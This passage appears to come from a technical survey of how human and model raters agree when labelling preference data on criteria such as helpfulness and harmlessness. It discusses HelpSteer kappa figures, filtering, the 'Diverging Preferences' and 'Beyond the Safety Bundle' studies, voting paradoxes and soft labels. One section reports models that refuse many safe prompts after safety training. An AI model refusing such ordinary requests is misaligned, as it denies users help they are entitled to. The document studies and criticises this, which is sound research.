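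More recently, *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) checked separate judgments against human raters, but it did not include an overall question for comparison. The paper presents a method for training models to give more helpful answers to sensitive requests without making them less safe. It used the language model Gemma 4 31B to compare responses separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, with ties allowed. On a random sample of 50 comparisons, the model matched the human raters' majority answer 75.5% of the time on helpfulness and 81.6% on harmlessness.

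With so few comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points, so the difference between the criteria could be due to chance. The figures also measure a model's agreement with the human majority, which can be high even when many raters disagreed with that majority. Ties make the harmlessness figure even harder to interpret. When Manoranjan and colleagues compared responses produced by their method with the original ones, before any retraining, the model rated more than 90% of the comparisons as ties on harmlessness. A rater that nearly always answers "tie" will agree with people whenever they see no difference, but that agreement shows little about whether it can identify the more harmful response when there is one.

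### When the disagreement moves to the weighing

Asking about each criterion separately helps most when raters judge a pair the same way on each criterion, differ only in how they weight the criteria, and leave the developer to combine the answers. With the three raters from the start of this section, a developer could give both criteria equal weight and label A the winner every time, and the 2–1 split would disappear from the data. The rater who preferred B would still prefer it, but the label would reflect the developer's priorities. If the raters combined their own answers instead, the split would return.

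Asking about each criterion separately raises agreement much less when raters disagree about what a criterion means or whether a response meets it. Two raters who disagree about whether a factual error is harmful will still disagree when asked about harmlessness separately. A clearer definition or a narrower question may help, as in BeaverTails. Separate answers at least show the developer which criterion raters disagree about, which an overall label would not.

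Even when separating the criteria only moves the disagreement, it can make the weights easier to change. Cao and colleagues kept the models' attribute answers unchanged and learned new weights from each source's own preference labels. Average agreement with labels held back for testing rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and it improved for all 21 models. The average gain was 3.99 percentage points when excluding one source whose style differences made its labels unusually easy to predict.

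The new weights depend heavily on which labels the developer uses. In Nectar, whose labels come from AI raters, choosing the wordier response matched the label 79% of the time. In PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks, it matched only 27% of the time. Two developers with identical attribute answers could therefore train their models toward opposite preferences on length if each fit weights to a different one of these datasets.

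## Why is agreement higher on some criteria than on others?

Raters tend to agree less on a criterion if its definition is unclear, if the responses barely differ on it, if they lack the knowledge to judge it, or if they want different things from a response. The published figure also depends on which ratings the developer kept. An early dataset from Nvidia shows most of these effects, because its developers reported agreement on five criteria at three stages of the project.

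### Five criteria at three stages

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 US-based raters score pairs of responses, mostly to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online. Raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The complexity and verbosity scales describe a response without judging it, so a 4 on verbosity means only that the answer is wordy. Raters also marked responses safe or unsafe, but the published agreement figures don't cover that question.

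The table shows quadratic weighted kappa at each stage, followed by two statistics for the final scores.

| Criterion | Kappa at first | Kappa after improvements | Kappa after final filter | Correlation with helpfulness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
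| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 | 0.76 |

At least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and the researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. The average was 3.41 raters per response, which implies that about one response in five needed the extra two. The researchers worked with Scale AI, the company that supplied the raters, to clarify the guidelines. Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. The second column of kappas reflects all these changes.

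In the final step, the researchers dropped a pair if the remaining raters still differed by more than 2 points on the helpfulness of either response. This removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations.

### How much of the agreement comes from filtering

Keeping only the raters who agree most raises kappa even if nobody judges any better. Suppose five raters toss coins to choose between two responses. At least three of the coins always match, so a developer who keeps three matching votes gets perfect agreement from guesswork. The effect is weaker with scores from 0 to 4, and most HelpSteer2 responses had only three raters. But the responses with five raters had the largest disagreements, which weigh heavily in quadratic kappa because a single 3-point difference counts as much as nine 1-point differences.

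Nvidia's next dataset illustrates how much filtering can raise measured agreement without any rater changing an answer. Alongside their scores, raters had compared the two responses directly, from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option to call a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for these raw comparisons. They then kept the three closest answers for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three still spanned more than 2 points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

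In their example, four raters answer −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three answers are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the response pair is discarded. If the second rater had answered 1 instead, the pair would have been kept and only the −3 would have been dropped. The rater who gave the −3 might have been careless, or might have been the only one to notice a false claim.

In HelpSteer2, the guidelines and the selection of raters changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the first rise in kappa (from 0.465 to 0.706 on helpfulness). The final step is easier to interpret because it only removed samples. Its cut-off was based on helpfulness alone, and agreement on the other criteria rose roughly in line with how closely they tracked helpfulness. Kappa rose by 0.085 on helpfulness, 0.078 on correctness, 0.041 on coherence, and about 0.01 on complexity and verbosity. The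 request for extra raters also depended only on helpfulness. Between the first stage and the last, the gap in kappa between helpfulness and verbosity doubled from 0.12 to 0.24, probably in part because of these helpfulness-based rules.

The high agreement on correctness is also tied to the agreement on helpfulness. Random error limits how closely two sets of scores can correlate. If raters' errors on helpfulness and correctness were independent, kappas of 0.79 would cap the correlation at about 0.79 for single ratings, or 0.92 for averages of three. The actual correlation was 0.94, so the errors must be linked. This is plausible because the same person gives both scores, and a rater who misses a false claim will probably score the response too high on both. The guidelines also describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so correctness can have a large influence on it.

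### When the responses barely differ

Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4 in HelpSteer2, so most responses had nearly the same score. We can estimate from the table how far apart raters were. The expected squared difference between two unrelated scores is about twice the variance, and 1 − κ is the fraction of that difference that remains when two raters score the same response. The typical difference is therefore about 0.8 points on helpfulness and 0.7 on coherence, or about 0.9 on both if the standard deviations describe averages of three raters.

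Either way, raters' scores were about as close on coherence as on helpfulness, and the results for complexity and verbosity were similar. Kappa was much lower on these three criteria mainly because the scores bunched together, as in the earlier example of legal summaries. So a kappa of 0.43 on coherence doesn't mean that raters found coherence harder to judge than helpfulness.

This also means agreement on a criterion can fall because models get better at it. In the original HelpSteer dataset, whose responses came from a weaker model, coherence averaged 3.30 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In HelpSteer2, the average was higher and the standard deviation was only 0.65. If raters' errors stayed the same size, this smaller spread alone would lower kappa. A developer who wants useful coherence labels needs responses that differ in coherence, which may mean including some from weaker models.

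A coarse scale can also hide differences that a direct comparison reveals. In HelpSteer2-Preference, when two responses had the same average helpfulness score on a five-point scale, raters comparing them directly still showed an overall preference for one in 45.5% of cases.

### Unclear guidelines and missing expertise

Some early disagreement in HelpSteer2 came from questions the guidelines had left open, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns in a conversation and how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. About 29% of the samples had more than one turn, so even careful raters could have disagreed on many of them if they interpreted coherence differently. Kappa for coherence rose from 0.169 to 0.387 after the improvements. A clearer definition might explain the rise, but the selection of raters changed at the same time.

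Missing expertise is a different problem, since a better definition of correctness won't help a rater who can't read the code in a response. HelpSteer2 mostly avoided this problem by removing non-English prompts and using simple rules to filter out code, because its raters weren't expected to be competent in either. Raters who couldn't verify an important claim could also mark themselves "not confident" about correctness.

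Nvidia later included these subjects again and hired specialists to judge them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), specialists labelled the 54% of 40,476 samples that covered science and technical subjects, code, or languages other than English. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 in every subset. That suggests raters can agree on specialist material, but without non-specialist ratings of the same tasks, it doesn't show how much the expertise helped. The figures also measure agreement on a single preference between two responses, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, so Nvidia's later datasets offer little evidence about agreement on separate criteria.

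### Differences of taste and values

Clear guidelines and expert raters won't remove disagreement between people who want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for such cases in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses, and left out pairs on which every answer was a tie or a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

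HelpSteer2 reports a kappa of 0.791 for helpfulness, about twice the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues found, partly because they included annotations that the released dataset leaves out. They also measured agreement on which response raters preferred, rather than on the scores themselves. MultiPref's raters compared responses directly, but HelpSteer2's scored each one, so the researchers subtracted one helpfulness score from the other to get each rater's preference. Suppose one rater gives responses A and B scores of 3 and 4, and another gives them 4 and 3. The raters are only one point apart on each response, which earns 94% of full credit in HelpSteer2's kappa, but they prefer opposite responses. The 0.389 figure is therefore closer to the right one for judging whether raters would choose the same winner, although it describes the data before filtering.

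Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
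| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, such as invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53. Raters could easily agree that the first is longer and still disagree about which is more helpful.

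The safety rows differ because the datasets contain different prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection designed to test harmlessness, and its raters disagreed on questions such as how to physically discipline a pet, where one response lists methods and the other rejects the idea. HelpSteer2's prompts come mainly from ordinary ChatGPT use. Agreement on harmlessness can therefore change a lot with the share of prompts where people disagree about what a chatbot should refuse.

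Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not mistakes. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. They inferred the causes by reading the responses, without asking the raters, and when three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58. They also labelled only pairs on which raters had disagreed. Many pairs differ in length, including some on which everyone agrees, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement.

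Raters' own explanations suggest something different. An earlier version of the Nvidia paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), used a language model to classify the reasons raters wrote for their choices, and only 5.9% mentioned style. But these reasons covered pairs in general, and the guidelines told raters to focus on substance. A rater who found a response too long might therefore have given a more acceptable reason for rejecting it.

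### Raters who disagree with themselves

Differences in taste between people can't explain why one rater gives the same response different scores on different days. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of inconsistency in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful various prompts are. The researchers used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

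By this test, 35.7% of the pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main figure is 19.9% of 683 pairs, but an appendix reports 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, which is closer to the appendix figure. The PRISM rate depends on which pairs the researchers count, so neither 19.9% nor 54.9% reliably estimates how often raters contradict themselves.

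Some of the inconsistent ratings were also reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller PRISM count, only 65 involved identical responses, and only 44 of those involved the same model. In those 44, the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave the scores 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive.

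The PluriHarms figure needs a similar correction, because it comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points 29.2% of the time and by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Differences of more than 30 points occurred 5.0% of the time for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24.2% of the time for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the reactor requests 100 and 0. Most people can tell that a question about a chief executive's degree is harmless, but few know enough about boron levels to recognise that the two reactor requests are equivalent.

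### What happened when researchers removed inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this result, they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random samples of the same rater's scores. A low ratio counted as consistent.

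Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those in the less consistent half. To test the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine the two comparisons, since the total of 28 flips would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, while 17 would be 18.6% of about 91.

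However, a rater whose scores vary within a theme may still be judging consistently. Suppose one rater gives 10 to a question about where a public figure studied and 90 to a request for a stranger's home address, while another gives 90 to both. The first has drawn a sensible distinction within the theme of privacy, but the second looks more consistent. A filter based on this ratio could therefore favour people who treat a whole theme as dangerous, which might explain part of the 13-point difference. The experiment shows that labels depend on which raters a developer keeps, but not that the new labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

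### How to tell error from real disagreement

The most direct test is to show raters some of the same items again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. A developer can then compare how often raters repeat their own choices with how often they agree with each other. Suppose two raters choose the same response on 70% of pairs. If each repeats their own choice 70% of the time, random inconsistency is enough to explain the disagreement. If each repeats their own choice 95% of the time, independent slips alone would leave them agreeing on about 95% of pairs, so they must have different settled views on about 28% of them.

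A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who misunderstands the definition of harmlessness will make the same mistake twice, and someone who doesn't know the safe dose of a drug may approve the same false claim twice. Raters can also be consistent but disagree with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three raters, one who takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third actionable. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to change something about the task and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

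| Cause of disagreement | Does the rater repeat their own answer? | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often not | More time or fewer items |
| Responses too similar | Often not | An option to call a tie, or pairs that differ more |
| Unclear definition | Usually | A narrower question, with examples |
| Missing expertise | Sometimes | Raters who can check the claim |
| Different tastes or values | Usually | None of these |

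Developers reach the diagnosis in the last row partly by ruling out the others, but they can also look for positive evidence of taste. If the same raters repeatedly choose the shorter response, their choices are unlikely to be mistakes. Finding these patterns takes many ratings per person, preferably of the same items. HelpSteer2's raters labelled about 75 examples each, compared with about 225 each in MultiPref, and HelpSteer2's raters rarely shared a set of items.

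Removing raters just because they often disagree with others, as Scale AI did for HelpSteer2, is risky. It removes people who click at random, but also people who reliably prefer something that most others don't. Showing raters some items twice would help separate the two groups, because only those who click at random would often contradict themselves.

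## Why can two criteria favour different responses?

Two criteria can favour different responses even when raters agree on each criterion. The cause may be the request, a limit on length, the wording of the criteria, or the models that wrote the responses.

### When the request or a length limit forces a choice

The clearest conflicts come from requests where helping causes the harm, such as the serial-killer request. A more complete answer to these is both more helpful and more harmful. Most requests aren't like this. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the clearest answer is usually also the safest.

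The criteria can also favour different responses when a request only looks dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on one criterion each. The model trained on helpfulness did better on safety tests where the right behaviour was to answer, but the model trained on harmlessness did better on several adversarial tests of helpfulness, including one of factuality. This is evidence that the two criteria are not simply opposites.

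*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* also reports that helpfulness and harmlessness partly align. It represents each criterion as a set of changes to a model's parameters, and the two sets pointed in somewhat similar directions. Trade-offs between the criteria were mild. However, the similarity could come from something both kinds of training encourage, such as fluent writing, so we can't use it to infer how often the criteria favour different responses in a pair.

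Criteria can also conflict over length. *ALARM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training with several rewards, gives the example that some people want concise summaries and others want comprehensive ones. A writer can make a poor summary both more concise and more comprehensive by replacing padding with facts. Once the padding is gone, every added fact makes the summary longer. The two criteria may therefore favour different summaries more often when both are good than when one is good and the other bad, since the bad one can be both longer and less complete.

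### How definitions create conflict

Which response a criterion favours depends on how developers define it. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the two parts of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, released in 2022. In the helpful part, about 73% of the data, workers asked a model for advice and chose the more helpful response. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful response, ignoring everything else. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm. Workers judged each pair on only one criterion, so the labels can't show whether the two criteria would favour different responses.

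The auditors read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem and gave advice. Another 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative. The remaining 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The auditors labelled each conversation just once, so the exact shares depend on individual judgments, but small errors wouldn't change the overall pattern.

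If raters compare responses only on harmfulness, a confused reply can beat a harmful one. Training on such pairs can make a model less helpful, even though a clear refusal with some useful advice would have been just as harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues tested this by training three small, older models with DPO. After training on only the helpful part of the data, the models refused at most 1.4% of either the safe or the unsafe prompts in the XSTest benchmark. After training on both parts, they refused 44–63% of unsafe prompts, but also 16–34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of one model's outputs, up from 0.1%. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they probably counted some apologies for not understanding the question as refusals.

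The same model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. No sensible definition of harmlessness requires this difference, so it isn't a real conflict between criteria. Yet half of the 100 papers the auditors surveyed treat the loss of helpfulness as a trade-off for safety. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that some conflicts are real, such as when a user asks for instructions on how to kill someone, but they object to using those cases to excuse failures that come from poor data.

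Whether two criteria favour different responses also depends on how the guide defines helpfulness. Under the BeaverTails guide, a detailed plan for a crime is more helpful than a refusal. If the guide had counted the user's long-term interests, the refusal might have ranked higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

A developer sometimes has to decide which end of a scale is better, as with verbosity. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) labelled pairs from the original HelpSteer dataset on correctness and verbosity, leaving out ties. Because there were no ties, switching the preference from wordier to shorter responses would make every conflicting pair consistent, and vice versa.

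### Models with different strengths

The choice of models can also change how often criteria conflict. In the audit, the version of GPT-2 trained only on the helpful part refused almost no unsafe prompts, while the version trained on both parts refused 61%. If a developer took one response from each version, about 61% of the pairs would contain one refusal and one response that didn't refuse. If both responses came from the helpful-only version, almost none would. Not every response that avoids refusing is helpful, especially from such an old model, but pairing the two versions would give the criteria far more chances to conflict on the same prompts.

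### Counting pairs with opposite winners

The simplest measure of conflict is the share of response pairs for which at least two criteria favour different responses. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated this share in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, using reward models as judges. The table compares their results with the share we would expect if the criteria were unrelated and never tied, which is 1 − 2^(1−K) for K criteria.

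| Source of prompts | Number of criteria | Conflicting pairs | Expected if criteria were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2 | 50–60% | 50% |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 29–44% | 87.5% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 58–80% | 93.8% |

HelpSteer has the highest share of conflicts, but it also has the most criteria, and they still agree more often than chance would predict. Helpfulness and harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF agree no more often than chance. These figures describe pairs that Vu and colleagues' method selected for labelling. The method tends to select conflicting pairs because a model in training can't match both criteria on such a pair, so it will learn something from at least one label. Random pairs would probably conflict less often.

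*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measures how often two reward models order a pair of responses the same way. On dialogue, they systematically disagreed. On TL;DR, a summarisation task, they agreed close to 50% of the time, which the paper describes as barely conflicting. But at 50% agreement, the two models still rank half of the pairs in opposite orders. The description makes sense only on average, because improving a response on one criterion would tend neither to help nor to harm it on the other.

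Lai and colleagues compare each criterion with an overall reward instead of with the other criteria. Of their four candidate criteria for question answering, factuality disagreed with the overall reward least often. This comparison helps in choosing a criterion to train on alongside the overall reward, but it doesn't measure conflict between criteria. If two criteria each disagree with the overall reward on 20% of response pairs, they could disagree with each other on anywhere from 0% to 40%.

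All these shares also leave out the size of the difference. A pair in which one response is much more helpful and barely more harmful counts as a conflict, just as the serial-killer pair does.

### Correlating the scores

Correlation takes the size of scores into account, but a high value can still leave many conflicts. If scores on two criteria follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of random pairs with opposite winners is

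1/2 − arcsin(ρ) / π

This gives 50% of pairs in conflict at a correlation of 0 and 33% at 0.5. At 0.94, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, about 11% of pairs would still conflict. The real share could be lower because a five-point scale produces many ties.

A correlation across a whole dataset also mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose responses to easy prompts score about 4 on both correctness and conciseness, and responses to hard prompts score about 1 on both. The overall correlation will be high even if, in every pair of responses to the same prompt, the more correct one is less concise. To avoid this, a developer can subtract one response's scores from the other's within each pair and correlate the differences.

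### Hummer's measure of conflict

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, proposed measuring conflict through its effect on a reward model. They first train the model on all the criteria and record its accuracy u_s on each criterion s. They then make one copy per criterion, train copy i further on criterion i alone, and record its new accuracy ū_i,s on every criterion. *Alignment Dimension Conflict* (ADC) averages the squared losses on the other criteria:

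ADC = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_(s≠i) (min(ū_i,s − u_s, 0))² / (n − 1) ]

Here n is the number of criteria, and any gain in accuracy counts as zero. Suppose extra training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 10 percentage points, and extra training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 8. ADC is then (10² + 8²) / 2 = 82.

Wu and colleagues also built a dataset, Hummer, to have a low ADC. GPT-4 compared 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and named 37 criteria. The researchers then used GPT-4 to reduce these to six: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. GPT-4 scored every response on all six, and the researchers assigned each pair to the criterion on which its two responses' scores differed most. A filtered version, Hummer-F, leaves out pairs where this difference was below 0.5. During training, the researchers sampled more pairs from criteria on which the reward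 model was performing poorly.

| Dataset | Number of criteria | ADC | Square root of ADC (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | 2 | 85.04 | 9.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.23 | 8.2 |
| Hummer | 6 | 11.04 | 3.3 |
| Hummer-F | 6 | 9.62 | 3.1 |

Without the adjusted sampling, ADC was 14.35 for Hummer and 12.92 for Hummer-F. Wu and colleagues' figures show about 5 to 9 times as much conflict in the older datasets, although their paper states 8 to 10 times. Because ADC squares the losses of accuracy, the typical loss is only two to three times as large in those datasets.

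Conflicting pairs can remain even when ADC is low. If response A is 3 points more accurate and response B is 2 points more concise, the pair is assigned to accuracy with A as the winner, and the label doesn't record that B is more concise.

A high ADC can have causes other than conflict. In Anthropic's dataset, the helpful part covers subjects such as cooking and history, while the harmless part contains many slurs and references to crime. A reward model that trains further on cooking questions may get worse at judging other subjects. Still, some evidence suggests a real trade-off. On prompts designed to elicit harm, extra training on helpfulness made the reward model prefer a harmful reply to a safe one 6.2 percentage points more often, and extra training on harmlessness reduced that rate by 22.5 points. ADC can't distinguish between the two causes or identify the pairs responsible.

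### When A wins every criterion but loses overall

All these measures require each criterion to have a clear winner, or at least a score. When raters disagree, their votes on the criteria can favour one response while their overall votes favour the other, even if no rater makes a mistake.

| Rater | More helpful | Safer | Gives more weight to | Overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Either | A |
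| 2 | A | B | Safety | B |
| 3 | B | A | Helpfulness | B |
| Majority | A, 2–1 | A, 2–1 | | B, 2–1 |

A developer who asks raters about each criterion separately would label A the winner, but would label B the winner if the same raters were asked for an overall choice. The criteria don't conflict by majority vote, so a filter that removes conflicting pairs would keep this one.

Political scientists know this as the *Ostrogorski paradox*, which Rae and Daudt analysed in 1976. A majority can vote for one party even though the other party's position is more popular on every issue. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses a broader definition, in which the paradox occurs if a proposal combining the most popular position on each issue loses a vote to another combination of positions. If the proposal loses to its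 exact opposite, the result is also called *Anscombe's paradox*. The three-rater example fits both definitions, because A has the majority position on every criterion and B has the opposite.

With three criteria, the paradox can occur even if everyone weights them equally. In a five-voter example from Baharav and colleagues, two voters prefer A on all three issues. The other three each prefer A on a different issue and B on the remaining two. A wins every issue 3–2, but B wins the overall vote 3–2. With two criteria, the paradox can occur only if raters weight them differently. If all three raters in the table cared more about safety, each would choose the response they found safer, and A would win.

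High enough agreement rules out Anscombe's paradox. Baharav and colleagues extend a rule by Wagner to voters with different weights. Under their version, the paradox can't occur if the majority positions have at least three-quarters of the voters' total weight behind them. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) describes a result from Laffond and Lainé that when issues count equally, the paradox can't occur if every two voters differ on fewer than about 41% of them. This may help with a long list of criteria, but two raters who differ on one of two criteria differ on 50%, which is over the limit.

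With three raters and two criteria, if A wins both criteria and one of those votes is unanimous, at least two raters prefer A on both, so A also wins overall. If A wins both criteria 2–1, B can still win overall. When the dissenting votes are independent and each rater is equally likely to give more weight to either criterion, this happens on one in six such pairs.

### When one impression affects every score

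Two criteria can also seem to favour the same response when they don't, because of the *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression of a response influences the scores for separate qualities. A rater who likes a well-written answer may also score it as more accurate and less harmful.

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness are unrelated, but each rater's general impression of a response raises or lowers both scores by the same amount. If that impression varies as much as the real differences on each criterion, the scores will have a correlation of 0.5. By the earlier formula, the share of conflicting pairs would then fall from 50% to 33%, so a third of the real conflicts would seem to have disappeared even though the responses were the same.

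*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Thorndike (1920) and Cooper (1981) on the halo effect in human ratings, along with recent evidence of related effects in language models. The linked errors on helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 may be another example, although the overlap between the two definitions could also explain them.

The evidence is less settled for model raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay scoring, first found that models had at least as much halo as trained people, but the models and people had used different scoring instruments. When they used the same instrument, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the human raters. Models may therefore be no more prone to halo than people, but the study doesn't show that they are free of it.

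*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has models judge one criterion at a time to reduce the risk that a general impression of the response affects every score. This stops a model from copying its answer on one criterion to the next, but the model may still form the same impression every time it reads the response. A developer can check for this by comparing how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlate when they come from the same rater and when they come from different raters. If the correlation is much stronger within one rater's scores, that rater's general impression is a likely cause. The check won't detect an impression that all the raters share.

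### Can separate criteria predict the overall choice?

If separate criteria capture what raters care about, ratings on them should predict overall choices. In *SPEECHCRITIC*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this on speech recordings. Native Japanese speakers heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it, then chose the better one. They also compared the two on speaker similarity, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, with ties allowed.

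For each criterion, the researchers calculated the vote share, counting ties as zero, then added the five results with equal weights. On 302 comparisons with three raters each, this sum predicted the majority's overall choice 93.0% of the time on held-out data. A model that could weight the criteria differently and use the rate of ties reached 92.1%. The difference is about three comparisons, so the extra flexibility had no clear benefit. For English and Spanish recordings, where raters agreed less, the equal-weight sum reached 82.6%.

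Huo and colleagues caution that these results don't show that the five criteria cover everything that matters, or that raters reached their overall choices by adding up their judgments on each criterion. Raters always gave the overall choice first, so they may have adjusted their later answers to match it. The instructions to judge each criterion independently and not penalise the same fault twice may have reduced this effect. On the test recordings, 55.1% of the judgments on separate criteria were ties, so raters weren't just repeating their overall choice five times. But their overall impression could still have influenced the judgments that weren't ties.

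How the researchers made the pairs may also have helped the prediction. They designed each group of recordings to vary on one criterion, for example by imitating either the right speaker or a different one. When two recordings differ mainly in one way, that difference will often decide both the sum and the overall choice. A set with more conflicts between criteria would be a harder test, because how raters weight the criteria would matter more.

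## How is rater agreement used to choose comparisons for training?

When several raters have judged the same pair, a developer must decide whether to train on it and how much weight to give it. Most rules start from the vote share on one criterion, v = (votes for A − votes for B) / n, where n is the number of raters. It is 1 for a 3–0 vote for A, 1/3 for a 2–1 vote for A, 0 for an even split and negative if B won. A rater who judges the pair a tie counts toward n but not toward either response, which is equivalent to giving each half a vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats ties in the MultiPref dataset this way. It also counts "slightly better" and "clearly better" as one vote each, which discards how strongly raters felt.

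Vote shares can take only a few values because few raters see each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports averages of 3.50 raters per pair in HelpSteer2, 4.00 in MultiPref and 7.56 in a set of Reddit summaries. If three raters can't choose a tie, every vote is 3–0 or 2–1, so cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.9 would keep the same pairs.

### Five ways to handle a split vote

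The strictest rule is to keep a pair of responses only if raters agree unanimously on every criterion. A developer can instead set a threshold for each criterion, such as a simple majority on helpfulness and unanimity on harmlessness. HelpSteer2's final filter used a threshold for agreement on helpfulness alone. Developers can also collect more ratings on pairs that raters disagree on before deciding whether to keep them.

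A developer can also keep every pair and change how much it affects training. Let Δ be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. An ordinary label in favour of A gives the loss −log σ(Δ), which training tries to reduce. Multiplying this loss by the size of the vote share makes a 2–1 pair count a third as much as a 3–0 pair. Alternatively, the developer can convert the vote share into a *soft label*, p = (1 + v) / 2, which is the fraction of raters who chose A when there are no ties. The loss is then

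−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

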